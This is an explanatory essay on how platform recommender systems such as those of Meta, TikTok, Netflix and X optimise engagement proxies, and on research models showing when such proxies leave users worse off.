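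Meta's current explanations are less specific than the leaked formula. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the system gathers signals such as a user's past engagement, predicts which public posts the user will find "most relevant and valuable", and ranks posts higher if it expects them to "provide more value". A model has to learn from recorded examples, and those available are mostly engagement, though Meta's wording suggests that the model predicts value directly. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, was more specific in January 2025, when he told creators that the most important signals are watch time, likes and "sends", meaning posts that people forward to each other.

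Reuters reported that at a February 2026 trial in Los Angeles over harm to young users, a lawyer showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise the time people spent in the app by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg testified that Meta had since changed its approach. The emails predate the 2018 change, so they are evidence of the older goal rather than of how Meta ranks posts today.

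### TikTok and Netflix both want people to come back

In a public explanation from 2020, TikTok lists the factors that influence its For You feed and roughly indicates their relative importance, without giving numbers. For example, it describes watching a longer video to the end as a strong sign of interest, and being in the same country as the video's creator as a weak one.

In December 2021 the *New York Times* described an internal document, *TikTok Algo 101*, that the company's engineers in Beijing had written for colleagues who weren't technical. It contained a simplified scoring formula:

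score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playing time) × V(playing time) + P(play) × V(play)

This is a weighted sum of predictions like X's, where the Vs are the weights and E(playing time) is the expected playing time. The document did not give the Vs, but it stated that the system's purpose was to increase the number of daily users. It also named two measures the company had chosen to improve for that purpose, "retention" (whether people come back) and "time spent".

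In October 2024, NPR read passages that Kentucky had failed to black out properly in its lawsuit against TikTok. In one, a project manager had written about a tool that prompts teenagers to stop after an hour: "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." One employee's remark doesn't establish company policy, but it is consistent with the engineers' document.

Netflix makes most of its money from subscriptions, although it has also sold a cheaper plan with adverts since 2022. On the plans without adverts, an extra hour of viewing earns it nothing that month. Its recommender is still central to the business. In a 2015 paper, two Netflix executives, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, estimated that recommendations influenced about 80% of streaming, and *Recommender systems and competitive harm* (Pires et al., 2025) still cites that figure.

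Netflix says on its help page that it estimates how likely a member is to watch each title, using the member's history, the choices of similar members, and facts such as the genre and the time of day. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (2024), its engineers describe a more ambitious target, long-term satisfaction. They treat members' decisions to keep paying as the best available sign of satisfaction, but find them hard to use directly because they come late, depend on other things such as a new series or a rival's prices, and can rarely be traced to a particular recommendation.

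So the engineers score each recommendation with a "proxy reward", which is designed to track long-term satisfaction more closely than a play alone does. The score should go up if someone finishes a season in a day, but down if they then give it a thumbs-down. Some of this feedback arrives weeks after the recommendation, so another model predicts it.

This proxy captures more than watching alone, but speed is an unreliable sign of satisfaction. The owner of the smart pantry also finished every bag of Doritos quickly. The thumbs-down helps only with the members who give one.

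The comparison suggests that a platform's source of income affects its choice of signals less than one might expect. TikTok sells adverts and Netflix mostly sells subscriptions, yet both want people to return and use viewing behaviour to predict whether they will. The source of income matters more when a satisfied user watches less, because a platform funded by adverts loses advertising income while a subscription service loses little.

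### Why aims and proxies diverge

Some of the gap would exist even if companies cared only about their users, because nobody can measure satisfaction directly. The rest has commercial causes. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) notes that some platforms call their scoring formula a "value model", and that it combines value to the user, the platform, the people who supply the content, and society. A help page that says the recommender shows people what is valuable to them mentions only value to the user.

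Advertising is the simplest case. Suppose a feed shows one advert for every five posts and earns one cent per advert. A user who scrolls through 50 more posts sees ten more adverts, which earns the platform ten cents whether or not the user is glad to have stayed. If the platform's teams test two formulas and keep the one that earns more, the formula will gradually come to favour longer sessions, even if the platform deceives no one.

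*Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) gives the fullest list of such motives. It starts from a benchmark of independent advice, roughly what an adviser with no stake in the outcome would recommend, and sets out fifteen other objectives that can lead a platform to depart from it.

| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Immediate income or data | Earning from other firms' sales; selling the platform's own products; capturing more of what users would be willing to pay; sponsored recommendations; creating space for adverts; learning users' preferences |
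| Future value | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand to suit operations; making users dependent on the firm's other services; protecting the platform's position as a gateway |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion on behalf of others; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; integrity and safety |

Engagement is only one of the fifteen entries. A platform could stop optimising for it and still favour its own products or the sellers who pay the highest commission. Departures from the benchmark do not always harm users. Removing a scam or giving public health advice more prominence is also a departure.

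X's code contains examples of several entries. It can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place in a feed, partly so that X can learn whether people like it. This helps X, and possibly the small account, more than it helps the person scrolling past. The 2023 code also multiplied the scores of authors who paid for a blue tick by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 release no longer applies these boosts, but the model still receives an author's paid status as an input, and nobody outside X can see what effect this has.

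The code does not show why X added the boosts. They made a subscription more attractive, which is a commercial motive, but X could also say that paying accounts are less likely to be bots, which is a safety motive. Franck and Peitz call this an inferential gap between a platform's design levers and its objectives. Internal emails and targets are therefore valuable evidence even when the formula is public.

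Commercial bias doesn't depend on gullible users either. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) models a monopolist that recommends its product to particular customers, who can judge it only after trying it. The paper identifies conditions in which the firm recommends purchases that make society worse off. A simplified example with a fixed price shows how this could happen. A product costs £6 to make and sells for £10. It is worth £14 each to 100 people and £4 each to another 50, but only the seller knows which group each person is in.

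If the seller recommends the product only to the first group, it makes £400. If it recommends the product to everyone, the product is worth £10.67 on average to those who receive the recommendation, which is still more than the price. A sensible customer who knows what the seller is doing will therefore buy, and the seller makes £600, but the 50 people in the second group each lose £6. The seller can include some bad recommendations because its recommendations are good enough on average for people to follow them.

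In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, Hildebrandt argues that recommendations exist to raise sales or advertising revenue, since that is the priority of those who pay for them, and that we shouldn't be surprised if a system that infers preferences learns to favour "lucrative preferences". This explains the incentive convincingly, but it is too simple to describe every decision. Introducing watch time as a target reduced YouTube's views by a fifth, and Zuckerberg told investors in early 2018 that recent changes, such as showing fewer viral videos, had cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. Both companies could accept these short-term declines, and both probably expected to gain in the long run.

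### The platforms' case for engagement

Even without advertising, platforms would have reason to use engagement data, which is far more plentiful than survey answers and arrives quickly. A team that changes the ranking in the morning can see by evening whether people are clicking less.

The slower measures are much harder to work with. Suppose 5% of a streaming service's members cancel each month, and its engineers want to know whether a new formula would cut this to 4.9%. A standard rule of thumb is that each group in the test needs about 16 × p(1−p)/d² people, where p is the cancellation rate and d is the difference to detect. With p = 0.05 and d = 0.001, that is 760,000 people per group, and the test takes a month. The effect is worth finding, because a service with 50 million members would have 50,000 fewer cancellations a month. But a company that tests hundreds of changes a year can't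 run every test this way.

Engagement is also related to whether people return. Someone who never finds anything to watch will eventually cancel, and a social network is in trouble if its users stop posting and replying, as Facebook's staff feared in 2017. A platform can test this by checking whether users who engage more this month are more likely to still be there next year. If they are, it has some reason to think its proxy tracks something beyond clicks.

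That reason supports a narrower claim than the ones on the help pages. Returning is itself a proxy for being well served, and people may also return because they forgot to cancel, because all their friends use the same app, or because they have a habit they would like to break. A platform that predicts return visits perfectly has good evidence about its future income, but to show that it delivers "value" or "content you enjoy", it would need evidence that the people who return are glad they did.

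## When does optimising a proxy leave the user worse off?

Whether a recommendation leaves someone worse off depends on what it is compared with. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) describe a person who follows a recommendation to a highly rated restaurant across town, sits in traffic and wishes they had gone to a nearby cafe. Suppose the meal is worth £30 more to them than the bill, and the trip costs them £20 in time and fuel. They are £10 better off than if they had stayed in. But if going to the cafe would have left them £15 better off than staying in, the recommendation left them £5 worse off than the cafe would have. Uğurel and Yabe propose a separate test for each kind of loss, and would have a recommender hold back or suggest something safer when a suggestion fails a test.

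Most theoretical work on the subject compares the items a platform showed with the best items it could have shown. By this more demanding standard, a user who benefits from a feed every day can still be much worse off than they would have been with the best items.

### Why the top items disappoint

Even a proxy with no systematic bias overrates the items at the top of the list. Suppose that an item's score u is its true value to the user, v, plus a random error e. Value and error are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same variance. The expected value of an item with score u is then:

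E(v | u) = u × var(v) / (var(v) + var(e)) = u/2

An item that scores 1 is worth 0.5 less than its score on average, and one that scores 4 is worth 2 less. The platform shows people the items with the highest scores, and those scores overstate their value the most. If v and e each have a standard deviation of 1 and the catalogue holds 1,000 items, the highest score will be about 4.6. The item with that score will be worth about 2.3 on average, although the best item in the catalogue is worth about 3.2.

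Users get less value than the score suggests, but they still do well, since an average item is worth zero and no other way of using these scores would pick a better item. The ranking goes wrong when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the platform has little data on new videos, so their error variance is 4 instead of 1 and their expected value is u/5. A new video that scores 5 then ranks above an established video that scores 3, even though the new video is worth 1 on average and the established one 1.5. The platform can fix this by discounting uncertain scores, if it knows how uncertain they are.

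### When clicks and value conflict

A proxy can also be higher for items that are worse for the user. Suppose users click on a celebrity headline 30% of the times they see it, and each click leaves them worse off by 0.5 because the article isn't what the headline promised. They click on a long investigative report only 10% of the time, but each click leaves them better off by 2.

| | Chance of a click | Value per click | Expected value per showing |
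|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity headline | 0.30 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| Investigative report | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |

Ranking by clicks puts the headline first. Over 1,000 showings, users lose 150 when they could have gained 200. More data wouldn't help, because the click rates are already exact. Choosing between the two by coin toss would serve users better than ranking by clicks, with an average gain of 25 over 1,000 showings.

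A click can have negative value because the user gives up something that the proxy doesn't measure. Uğurel and Yabe define the value of an outing as the benefit of the activity minus the cost of getting there, and argue that engagement signals carry information about the benefit but very little about the cost. For a video, the user mainly gives up the time it takes to watch.

### Impulse and reflection

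In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, where the Ana and Ben example comes from, the harm to the user is again wasted time. Here p is the chance that a video draws the user's impulsive side on to the next one. The reflective side decides whether to open the app, and it correctly anticipates how much time the impulsive side will waste.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. It can't observe happiness, so it picks the content that produces the longest sessions. Any harm in the model therefore comes from the proxy rather than from a profit motive. A browser extension that reordered a feed for the user's benefit, using only their past activity, would have the same problem.

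Suppose the reflective side has a 50% chance of wanting to continue after each video (q = 0.5), a wanted video is worth 3 and the user's time is worth 1 per video. With no impulsive viewing, the user watches two videos on average and gains 4. The table shows what happens as the platform moves to increasingly "moreish" content, which has a higher p. A wanted video is always worth 3 in the third column, but is worth 3 + 2p in the fourth, where moreish videos are also more enjoyable.

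| Moreishness (p) | Average videos per session | Net benefit, value fixed | Net benefit, value rises with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.88 | 9.3 | User stays away | 0.2 |

If the value is fixed, every increase in engagement makes the user worse off. Sessions get longer until p reaches 0.8, where the user only just breaks even. Beyond that point the platform's figures collapse because the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises session length always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

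If the value rises with p, the user gains from the first increase in moreishness and is best off at p = 0.5, with sessions of three videos. Above that, engagement keeps rising while the benefit falls. Up to p = 0.8, session lengths are the same in both cases, so the platform can't tell from them which case it is in.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the most engaging content can differ from the best content for the user in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per video. The second can happen without any impulsive viewing. Suppose each video takes up time worth 1 to the user. One clear video about mending a tap, worth 5, gives a net benefit of 4. A series that spreads the same repair over four videos worth 1.5 each produces four times the engagement but a net benefit of only 2.

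The model favours platforms by assuming that the reflective side forecasts correctly, so users never lose on average compared with staying away. Real people can misjudge their own habits. With the value fixed at 3, someone who believes p is 0.75 when it is really 0.9 expects to gain 1 from each visit but actually loses 5. The model is also biased against platforms, because it counts everything the user watches after the reflective side has had enough as worthless.

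### Good choices from a poor menu

Engagement ranking can leave people much worse off even if they have perfect self-control. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a user who always picks the best option available. In each round the platform shows two items, and the user takes one of them or an outside option, such as closing the app. The outside option is worth zero on average, and the value of every option varies randomly from round to round.

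Items are either popular or niche. Everyone gets about the same value from popular items. A small share of users, f, are fans of the niche items and value them at (1−f)/f, while everyone else values them at −1, so their average value across all users is zero. If 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them.

Suppose a popular item is worth 1 to a user, and a niche item is worth 99 to its fans, who make up 1% of users. A user who sees two popular items chooses one of them 84% of the time. If the platform replaces one with a niche item, engagement among non-fans falls to 76%, while fans choose something almost every time. The platform loses about nine percentage points of engagement from 99% of its users and gains about fifteen from the other 1%. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items. A fan's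 choice of a niche item counts the same towards engagement as a mild preference for a popular one, although it is worth 99 times as much to the user.

The proposed alternative is a rule called PEAR (posterior-based exploration-driven adaptive recommendations). It starts by showing each user one popular and one niche item. After every choice, it updates the probability that this user is a fan. It keeps showing the mixture until that probability falls below its starting value, then switches to popular items only. When fans are very rare, one refusal is enough to trigger the switch, because a fan would almost never pass over the niche item. About 91% of non-fans refuse in the first round. The platform therefore loses roughly a tenth of one choice per user, once, while fans benefit in every later round.

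The table gives the results for very rare fans, relative to showing only popular items. The discount factor is the weight the platform gives to the next round relative to the current one, so a platform with a factor of zero considers only the current round.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
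| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform could make its users 50% better off by giving up about 0.1% of its engagement, without measuring how much they value anything. Besbes and colleagues found a similar pattern in numerical tests of a simpler rule that needs no prior knowledge of users' tastes. The rule shows everyone a mixture of the two types for a fixed number of rounds, then gives each user the type they chose more often.

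The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that the rarer fans are, the more they value niche items. If 1% of users were fans and valued a niche item at 10 instead of 99, the same arithmetic would give a long-run gain of about 4%. The model also has only one kind of niche and assumes that users never tire of anything.

Real recommenders may also be better than this one at learning what each user likes. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix users in which a better recommender raised engagement and shifted viewing from a few superstar titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones. The paper attributes the shift to the better system learning more about individual tastes from limited data, and so relying less on general popularity. This is evidence against the idea that pursuing engagement always narrows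 what people watch, although obscure titles did not gain.

### When people respond to the measure

All of these losses can occur even if nobody changes their behaviour because of the ranking, but in practice people do. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* traces this problem, known as the Goodhart effect, to the economist Charles Goodhart. He warned in 1975 that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when someone relies on it to control what people do. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later said more simply that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

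Suppose that 100 posts on a platform attract many replies, and 80 of them are good. The platform therefore starts ranking posts by replies, and people respond by writing 200 posts that ask needless questions just to get replies. Now only 80 of the 300 posts with the most replies are good, down from 80% to 27%. Replies have become a much weaker sign of quality, even though readers' tastes haven't changed and the platform still counts replies correctly. X has a label for posts of this kind, which suggests that its engineers have seen something similar.

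A test that compares two ranking rules on the same set of posts can miss much of the difference between them, because creators adjust what they make to whatever the platform rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) includes this adjustment in a theoretical model that compares engagement ranking with random recommendations and with an ideal system that ranks directly by quality. In the model, each of the three leads to a different catalogue.

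Hildebrandt stresses that people who optimise a proxy needn't be cheating. She takes the example of universities from Strathern. When careers depend on publication counts, researchers learn to publish slight variations of the same work. New journals emerge to publish the extra articles, but nobody has time to read them all, so universities depend even more on citation counts to judge them. Most of the people involved are following what has become common sense in their profession.

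Hildebrandt applies the same reasoning to the audience. People guess how a system is profiling them and adjust their behaviour, whether or not they guess correctly. For example, someone might avoid a video they are curious about because they don't want a week of similar ones. The log then wrongly records a lack of interest. Machine learning of this kind relies on future data resembling past data, an assumption she argues is wrong for human behaviour. She concludes that better metrics may make the Goodhart effect worse, since people will respond to those as well.

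People clearly do adapt, but she doesn't estimate how much or how fast. A platform that retrains its model every day only needs tomorrow's behaviour to roughly resemble today's. Some proxies are also much easier to distort than others. An author can attract replies with one provocative sentence, but getting people to say a month later that they were glad to have read a post is much harder. The Goodhart effect is therefore a reason to expect every proxy to get worse with use, though not necessarily at the same rate.

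### Learning from its own recommendations

A recommender also changes the behaviour it learns from. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed preferences who each chose one item per round, with ten new items arriving every round. Like real users, they favoured items near the top of the list, and would choose the tenth item over the first only if it was worth more than six times as much to them.

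Chaney and colleagues measured how alike people's behaviour became by pairing each user with the person most similar to them according to the recommender, then dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. If two people have each chosen 20 items and share five, the figure is 5/35, or 0.14. They compared the result with that of an ideal recommender that used everyone's true preferences.

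When Chaney and colleagues trained each recommender once, users became slightly more alike, then drifted back to the ideal level of similarity. When they retrained it every round on the choices it had influenced, users' similarity rose steadily above that level, with no matching gain in value. The users who got the least value from the system also tended to be those whose behaviour had converged the most. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with minority tastes may bear most of the harm.

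*T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a toolkit for such simulations, rebuilt the study from its published description and ran 400 trials per recommender instead of the original ten. The numbers differed, but the pattern was the same. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a fluke or the result of a programming error, although both simulations use the same assumptions about how people choose.

Recommendations may also change what people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that a system trained to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to make its users easier to satisfy. Suppose a person with broad tastes sees one recommendation per session and clicks on 60% of them, which gives six clicks over ten sessions on average. If the system instead spends the first two sessions pushing one narrow genre, the click rate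 falls to 30%, but the person then likes little else and clicks 90% of the time in the remaining eight. The total rises to 0.6 + 7.2 = 7.8 clicks. A system trained only on the next click would not push the genre, because 30% is less than 60%.

The paper proposes that designers estimate such shifts before releasing a system and keep them within a "safe" range, such as the shifts people would have undergone without it. Its evidence that this can work comes from simulations. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that people may welcome a shift that a recommender causes. Someone who wants to learn to enjoy opera would be pleased if their feed helped. A designer needs to know people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what they prefer, to tell this person from one who regrets becoming absorbed in celebrity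 gossip. The objection seems right, and it makes the problem harder, because both people's clicks will look enthusiastic after the change.

### Overfamiliarity

In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, the marketing scholar Samsun Knight (2026) describes a model in which exposure alone changes people's tastes. People need to hear an unfamiliar style several times before they appreciate it, and they tire of it if they hear it too often, so enjoyment plotted against familiarity forms an upside-down U. Engagement therefore depends on how familiar a song's style is as well as how good the song is, and a good song may get low engagement because the listener isn't used to it yet.

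A platform that understands this pattern can still go wrong, because it usually tests changes over weeks or months, while tastes develop over years. Suppose a familiar style gives a listener 6 units of enjoyment in the first month and half a unit less each month after that, down to a minimum of 3. A new style gives 2 units in the first month and one more each month after that, up to 8.

| Length of test | Total from the familiar style | Total from the new style |
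|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 2 |
| 3 months | 16.5 | 9 |
| 12 months | 46.5 | 75 |

A three-month test favours the familiar style by a wide margin. The new style doesn't catch up until the seventh month.

Knight also considers a platform that treats engagement as a fixed property of the content and overlooks the familiarity its own recommendations created. Such a platform can settle into what he calls a self-confirming equilibrium, in which all its predictions are correct as long as its behaviour doesn't change. Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that this platform's rate of trying new things eventually falls to zero. It may alternate between an overplayed good item and a poor one, never discovering that resting the good item would make it enjoyable again.

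In *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026), moderate prediction errors improve listeners' long-run welfare because they give listeners a break from overplayed music and expose them to unfamiliar music. Large errors do harm because the platform loses too much information about what people like. Salvador notes that this isn't a general argument for inaccuracy, since a platform could add variety on purpose.

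Knight's model is theoretical, and he tested it with simulations, not on listeners. Interviews for *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022) offer some anecdotal support. Several people complained of boredom with "familiar and similar items", and one said that personalisation "traps me in a boring circle", but others found a more varied list messy. In his main historical example, Knight suggests that a modern algorithm would have buried hip-hop in 1978 because listeners weren't used to it, but by his own account human gatekeepers also ignored it for years.

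His remedy of judging recommendations over longer periods also conflicts with the warning about preference shifts. A system optimised over years could develop a listener's taste for something new, but it could equally raise its score by narrowing the listener's taste. A longer horizon helps only if the measure being maximised is close to what the listener values.

### When engagement is a good guide

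Engagement can put items in the right order without matching value exactly. In the click example, the celebrity headline was three times as likely as the report to get a click. Ranking the headline first would have been correct if a click on it had been worth more than a third of a click on the report. Ranking by clicks goes wrong only when differences in value per click outweigh differences in click rates.

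Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for session length. Suppose that no content on the platform has a moreishness above a, and that the average value of a wanted video is always within b of some typical value v₀. If T is the average session length with the best possible content, the most a user can lose when the platform maximises engagement is:

2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

With a = 0.05, b = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 5, the loss is at most about 1.2, out of a total benefit of roughly 10. Both conditions are necessary for the guarantee. If a is 0.8 instead, the upper limit on the loss rises to more than 13, which is too large to guarantee anything.

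The theorem takes the content and the users' tastes as given. For its result to hold in practice, it must also be hard for creators to raise engagement without making something better, and the platform must try enough different items to learn what each person likes. A shop that suggests a customer's usual vegetables probably meets all these conditions, but a feed of autoplaying short videos from strangers competing for attention probably doesn't.

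Many platforms fall in between, and engagement may be a better guide to some of their decisions than to others. Two recipes for lentil soup are probably about equally tempting and equally useful, so the one that more people finish is probably better. Comparing completion rates for a recipe and a video of a celebrity quarrel is a much weaker guide to which one the viewer would be glad to have watched.

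## Can a recommender fail while its own figures report success?

A platform that both trains and judges its recommender by clicks may not notice when clicks stop reflecting what users like. In *When proxy-driven learning is no better than random*, Zobel, Vázquez-Abad and Lin (2022) used mathematics and simulations to show how much the two can differ. They attribute the problem to representational incompleteness, their term for the gap between what a system records about people and items and what matters to those people. They distinguish this from bias because the records in their examples are incomplete but contain no errors or unbalanced samples.

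The example is a simple film recommender with a single user. It has 100 categories, numbered 0 to 99, and in each round it shows 20 films, each from a different category. A category's score is the share of its showings that led to a click. In most rounds the system exploits these scores by showing films from the 20 highest-scoring categories. In the other rounds it explores by picking 20 categories at random, which gives neglected categories another chance. It explores less often over time.

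The true reward of a list is the number of films in it that the user can be expected to like. The system can't observe this, so it counts clicks instead.

In the control case, the user clicks on exactly the films they like. They have a 75% chance of liking a film from any of the first 50 categories and a 50% chance of liking one from the rest. The best possible list draws all 20 films from the first 50 categories and has an average reward of 20 × 0.75 = 15, while random lists would average 12.5. After 1,000 rounds the simulated reward had reached 14.95, so the learning rule works, although Zobel and colleagues note that many users wouldn't wait that long for good recommendations.

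The rule relies on an assumption from *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019). The paper's simulated user considers each item in a list independently, so a click on one film doesn't depend on which other films are in the list.

### A user who clicks until something pleases

Now suppose the user likes only one category and doesn't know what it is called. Zobel and colleagues give the example of foreign-language dark romantic mini-series. This user starts at the top of the list, clicks on each film to inspect it, and stops when they find one they like. The system counts every click as a like, even when the user clicks on all 20 films because they like none of them.

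If the user likes only category 5, the system eventually shows categories 0 to 5, in order, in every list. The user clicks on five films they don't want and then on the one they do. All six categories therefore have perfect scores, while later categories lose points because the user has already stopped. The system estimates a reward of 6, but the true reward is 1.

If the user likes only category 90, the outcome is much worse. Every category from 0 to 89 comes before category 90 in any list that contains both, so it always gets a click. Once the system has tried enough of these categories, more than 20 have perfect scores, and it breaks the tie by choosing the lowest numbers. Category 90 also has a perfect score, correctly, but its number is too high to make the list. The user clicks on all 20 films and likes none. The estimated reward rises to 20, the maximum, while the true reward falls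 towards zero as the system stops exploring. If the system kept exploring in one round out of ten, the true reward would settle at 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

In a less extreme case, the user has an 88% chance of liking a film from category 3, 62% for category 26, 54% for category 45 and 92% for category 77. According to Zobel and colleagues, the system settles on categories 0 to 19. Of the four categories the user might like, these include only category 3, so the true reward is 0.88. The user always clicks on the first four films, and in the 12% of cases where the user doesn't like the film from category 3, they also click on the other 16. The estimated reward is therefore 4 + 0.12 × 16 = 5.92.

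The table also shows the true reward that purely random lists would give. Each category appears in a fifth of random lists, so a user who likes one category gets 0.2 on average.

| What the user likes | Estimated reward | True reward | True reward of random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control case | About 15 | About 15 | 12.5 |
| Category 5 only | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Category 90 only | 20 | Falls towards 0 | 0.2 |
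| Categories 3, 26, 45 and 77 | 5.92 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The estimate is far too high in all three cases with the new user, but learning does worse than random only for category 90. For category 5, the true reward of 1 is the highest possible for any list. The user has to click through five unwanted films first, but the reward measure doesn't account for this.

In the four-category case, random lists would do worse than the learning system by Zobel and colleagues' own measure. They say random lists would do better in this case too, because the lists would sometimes include categories 26, 45 and 77. But the four probabilities add up to 2.96, and random lists would score a fifth of that, 0.59, compared with 0.88 for the learning system. Zobel and colleagues also calculate the chance that the user finds at least one film they like, which is 0.9983 for the best list. Random lists would score about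 0.48 on that measure, still worse than the learning system.

The list in that case probably doesn't settle as neatly as described either. A category that always appears below category 3 gets a click only about 12% of the time, so its score should fall. Categories that appear only in random lists should have higher scores, since category 3 is missing from four-fifths of those lists. The system should therefore keep swapping in other categories, sometimes including the three that the user likes, which would raise the true reward a little above 0.88.

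### What the result for category 90 depends on

Category 90 disappears only because the system breaks ties by number. The proof states this assumption, but the published outline of the simulation has the system break ties at random. Categories 0 to 90 would then all have perfect scores, and the system would choose 20 of those 91, so category 90 would appear in about 22% of lists. That is roughly as good as random instead of far worse. If the system still displayed each list in numerical order, the user would still click on everything and the estimate would still be 20.

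Shuffling the display order as well would eventually solve the problem. Whenever categories 12 and 90 appeared in the same list, category 12 would have a 50% chance of coming second and getting no click. After five such lists, it would have only a 1 in 32 chance of still having a perfect score, while category 90 would always keep its perfect score. Zobel and colleagues acknowledge that the liked category "surfaces" if the order is random, but warn that this could take longer than a real user would tolerate.

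Designers can also interpret the clicks differently. *DCM Bandits* (Katariya, Kveton and colleagues, 2016) models people who click on attractive search results until one satisfies them. The system never observes which result, if any, satisfied them. If someone clicks on the second and third of four results, the third may have satisfied them, or they may have looked at the fourth and found it unattractive. The paper's method still learned good lists, in simulations and in tests based on Yandex search logs, as long as it had approximate information about which positions people tend to stop at.

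That method wouldn't help the user who likes category 90, because it assumes that stopping depends on an item's position and not on the item itself. A cruder rule from the same paper, which counts only the last click in each list, would work better here because it would give category 90 a perfect score and most other categories a low one. But in Katariya and colleagues' simulation, learning with this rule worked less well than with their main method, because the rule discarded earlier clicks on results that were also attractive. The right way to interpret a click depends on why the person clicked, and Zobel and colleagues say the system doesn't have that information.

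Users can adapt too, but this doesn't necessarily help. Zobel and colleagues imagine that the user who likes category 5 learns to skip the first five films. The categories of those films then lose points, so the system moves category 5 up the list, into the part the user now skips.

### A category that the system does not label

The click-until-pleased user shows how a target proxy can fail, since a click no longer means that the user likes the item. In Zobel and colleagues' other main example, the clicks are accurate but the feature proxy fails. The user wants films from Spain, Mexico or Colombia and clicks on exactly those. The system labels films by genre, such as drama, comedy or horror, but not by country. At the start, half the films in every genre come from those three countries.

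This system fills each of the 20 places by drawing a category at random, so it can show several films from the same category. The probability of drawing a category is proportional to its score, which starts at 0.5 and goes up by one for every click. After each round, the system removes the films the user watched and replaces them with new ones, half of which suit the user on average. The films the user ignored stay in the catalogue. Each click therefore lowers the share of suitable films in that category, by one percentage point in the simulation.

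Suppose the user has clicked on ten dramas and no comedies, perhaps because the first lists happened to contain more dramas. The score for drama is 10.5 and the score for comedy is 0.5, so the system is 21 times as likely to pick a drama. But only 40% of the remaining dramas suit the user, compared with 50% of the comedies. Zobel and colleagues compare the system to a predator that depletes its prey, because each success makes it more likely to pick the same category again, even though fewer suitable items remain there.

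A recommender that picks categories at random spreads its choices evenly and did better in the simulation. At first about ten of its 20 films suit the user, and this number falls by about 0.2% with each list. Zobel and colleagues got similar results with upper confidence bound (UCB), a rule that raises the scores of categories it has seldom tried, so the result is not just due to using scores that can only go up.

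However, the harm is mainly delay. If 50% of the films in each category are suitable at the start, and each click lowers that share by one percentage point, each category can supply about 50 clicks. The 100 categories can therefore supply about 5,000, whichever method the recommender uses. The random recommender finds these films sooner, while the learning one wastes recommendations on categories it has nearly exhausted. Both end up with almost no suitable films left, because neither removes the films the user ignores.

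Zobel and colleagues also tested a version in which the catalogue doesn't run out, which they call full replenishment. After the user gives every film a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the system replaces all 20, liked or not. With random recommendations, the share of suitable films in each category stays around 50%, so about ten films in each list suit the user. The learning system still did slightly worse than random overall, although it was sometimes ahead. It still favours categories where it has just used up some of the good films, and neglects others after new films have improved them. With the UCB rule, the results were about the same as random.

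Learning fails to help here because there is almost nothing to learn. Every category starts with the same share of suitable films, so the system can't infer from a click on a drama whether the user would prefer another drama to a comedy. If 70% of the dramas and 10% of the horror films were in Spanish, the labels would be imperfect but useful, and a learning system could beat random choice until the suitable dramas ran low. Zobel and colleagues chose equal shares for simplicity, so their result applies to systems whose labels are completely uninformative rather than incomplete.

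The failure is visible in this case too. Zobel and colleagues point out that the user clicks only when happy, so clicks equal the true reward. As the good films run out, the platform would see its clicks fall. The system can't determine why clicks are falling or that random choice would do better, but a platform could automatically find out whether random choice does better by giving a small group of users random recommendations and comparing the clicks.

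### One user and nobody similar

Zobel and colleagues' system learns from one person, starting with no information about them. Most real recommenders also use the behaviour of similar people, which would help a lot with the hidden category. People who like Spanish-language films tend to watch many of the same titles, so a system could learn to group these films without a label for them. X's recommender, for example, finds posts by comparing lists of numbers learned from engagement, and doesn't need a fixed set of categories.

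Data from other people helps only if there is enough of it. *Provable benefits of representation learning* (2017) considers films whose genres the algorithm doesn't know. It proves that with data from only a few users, no algorithm can classify a new user much better than by guessing, because it has learned the genres of too few films. This limit becomes less strict as the number of users grows. A hidden taste shared by millions of people is therefore much easier to discover than one that is nearly unique.

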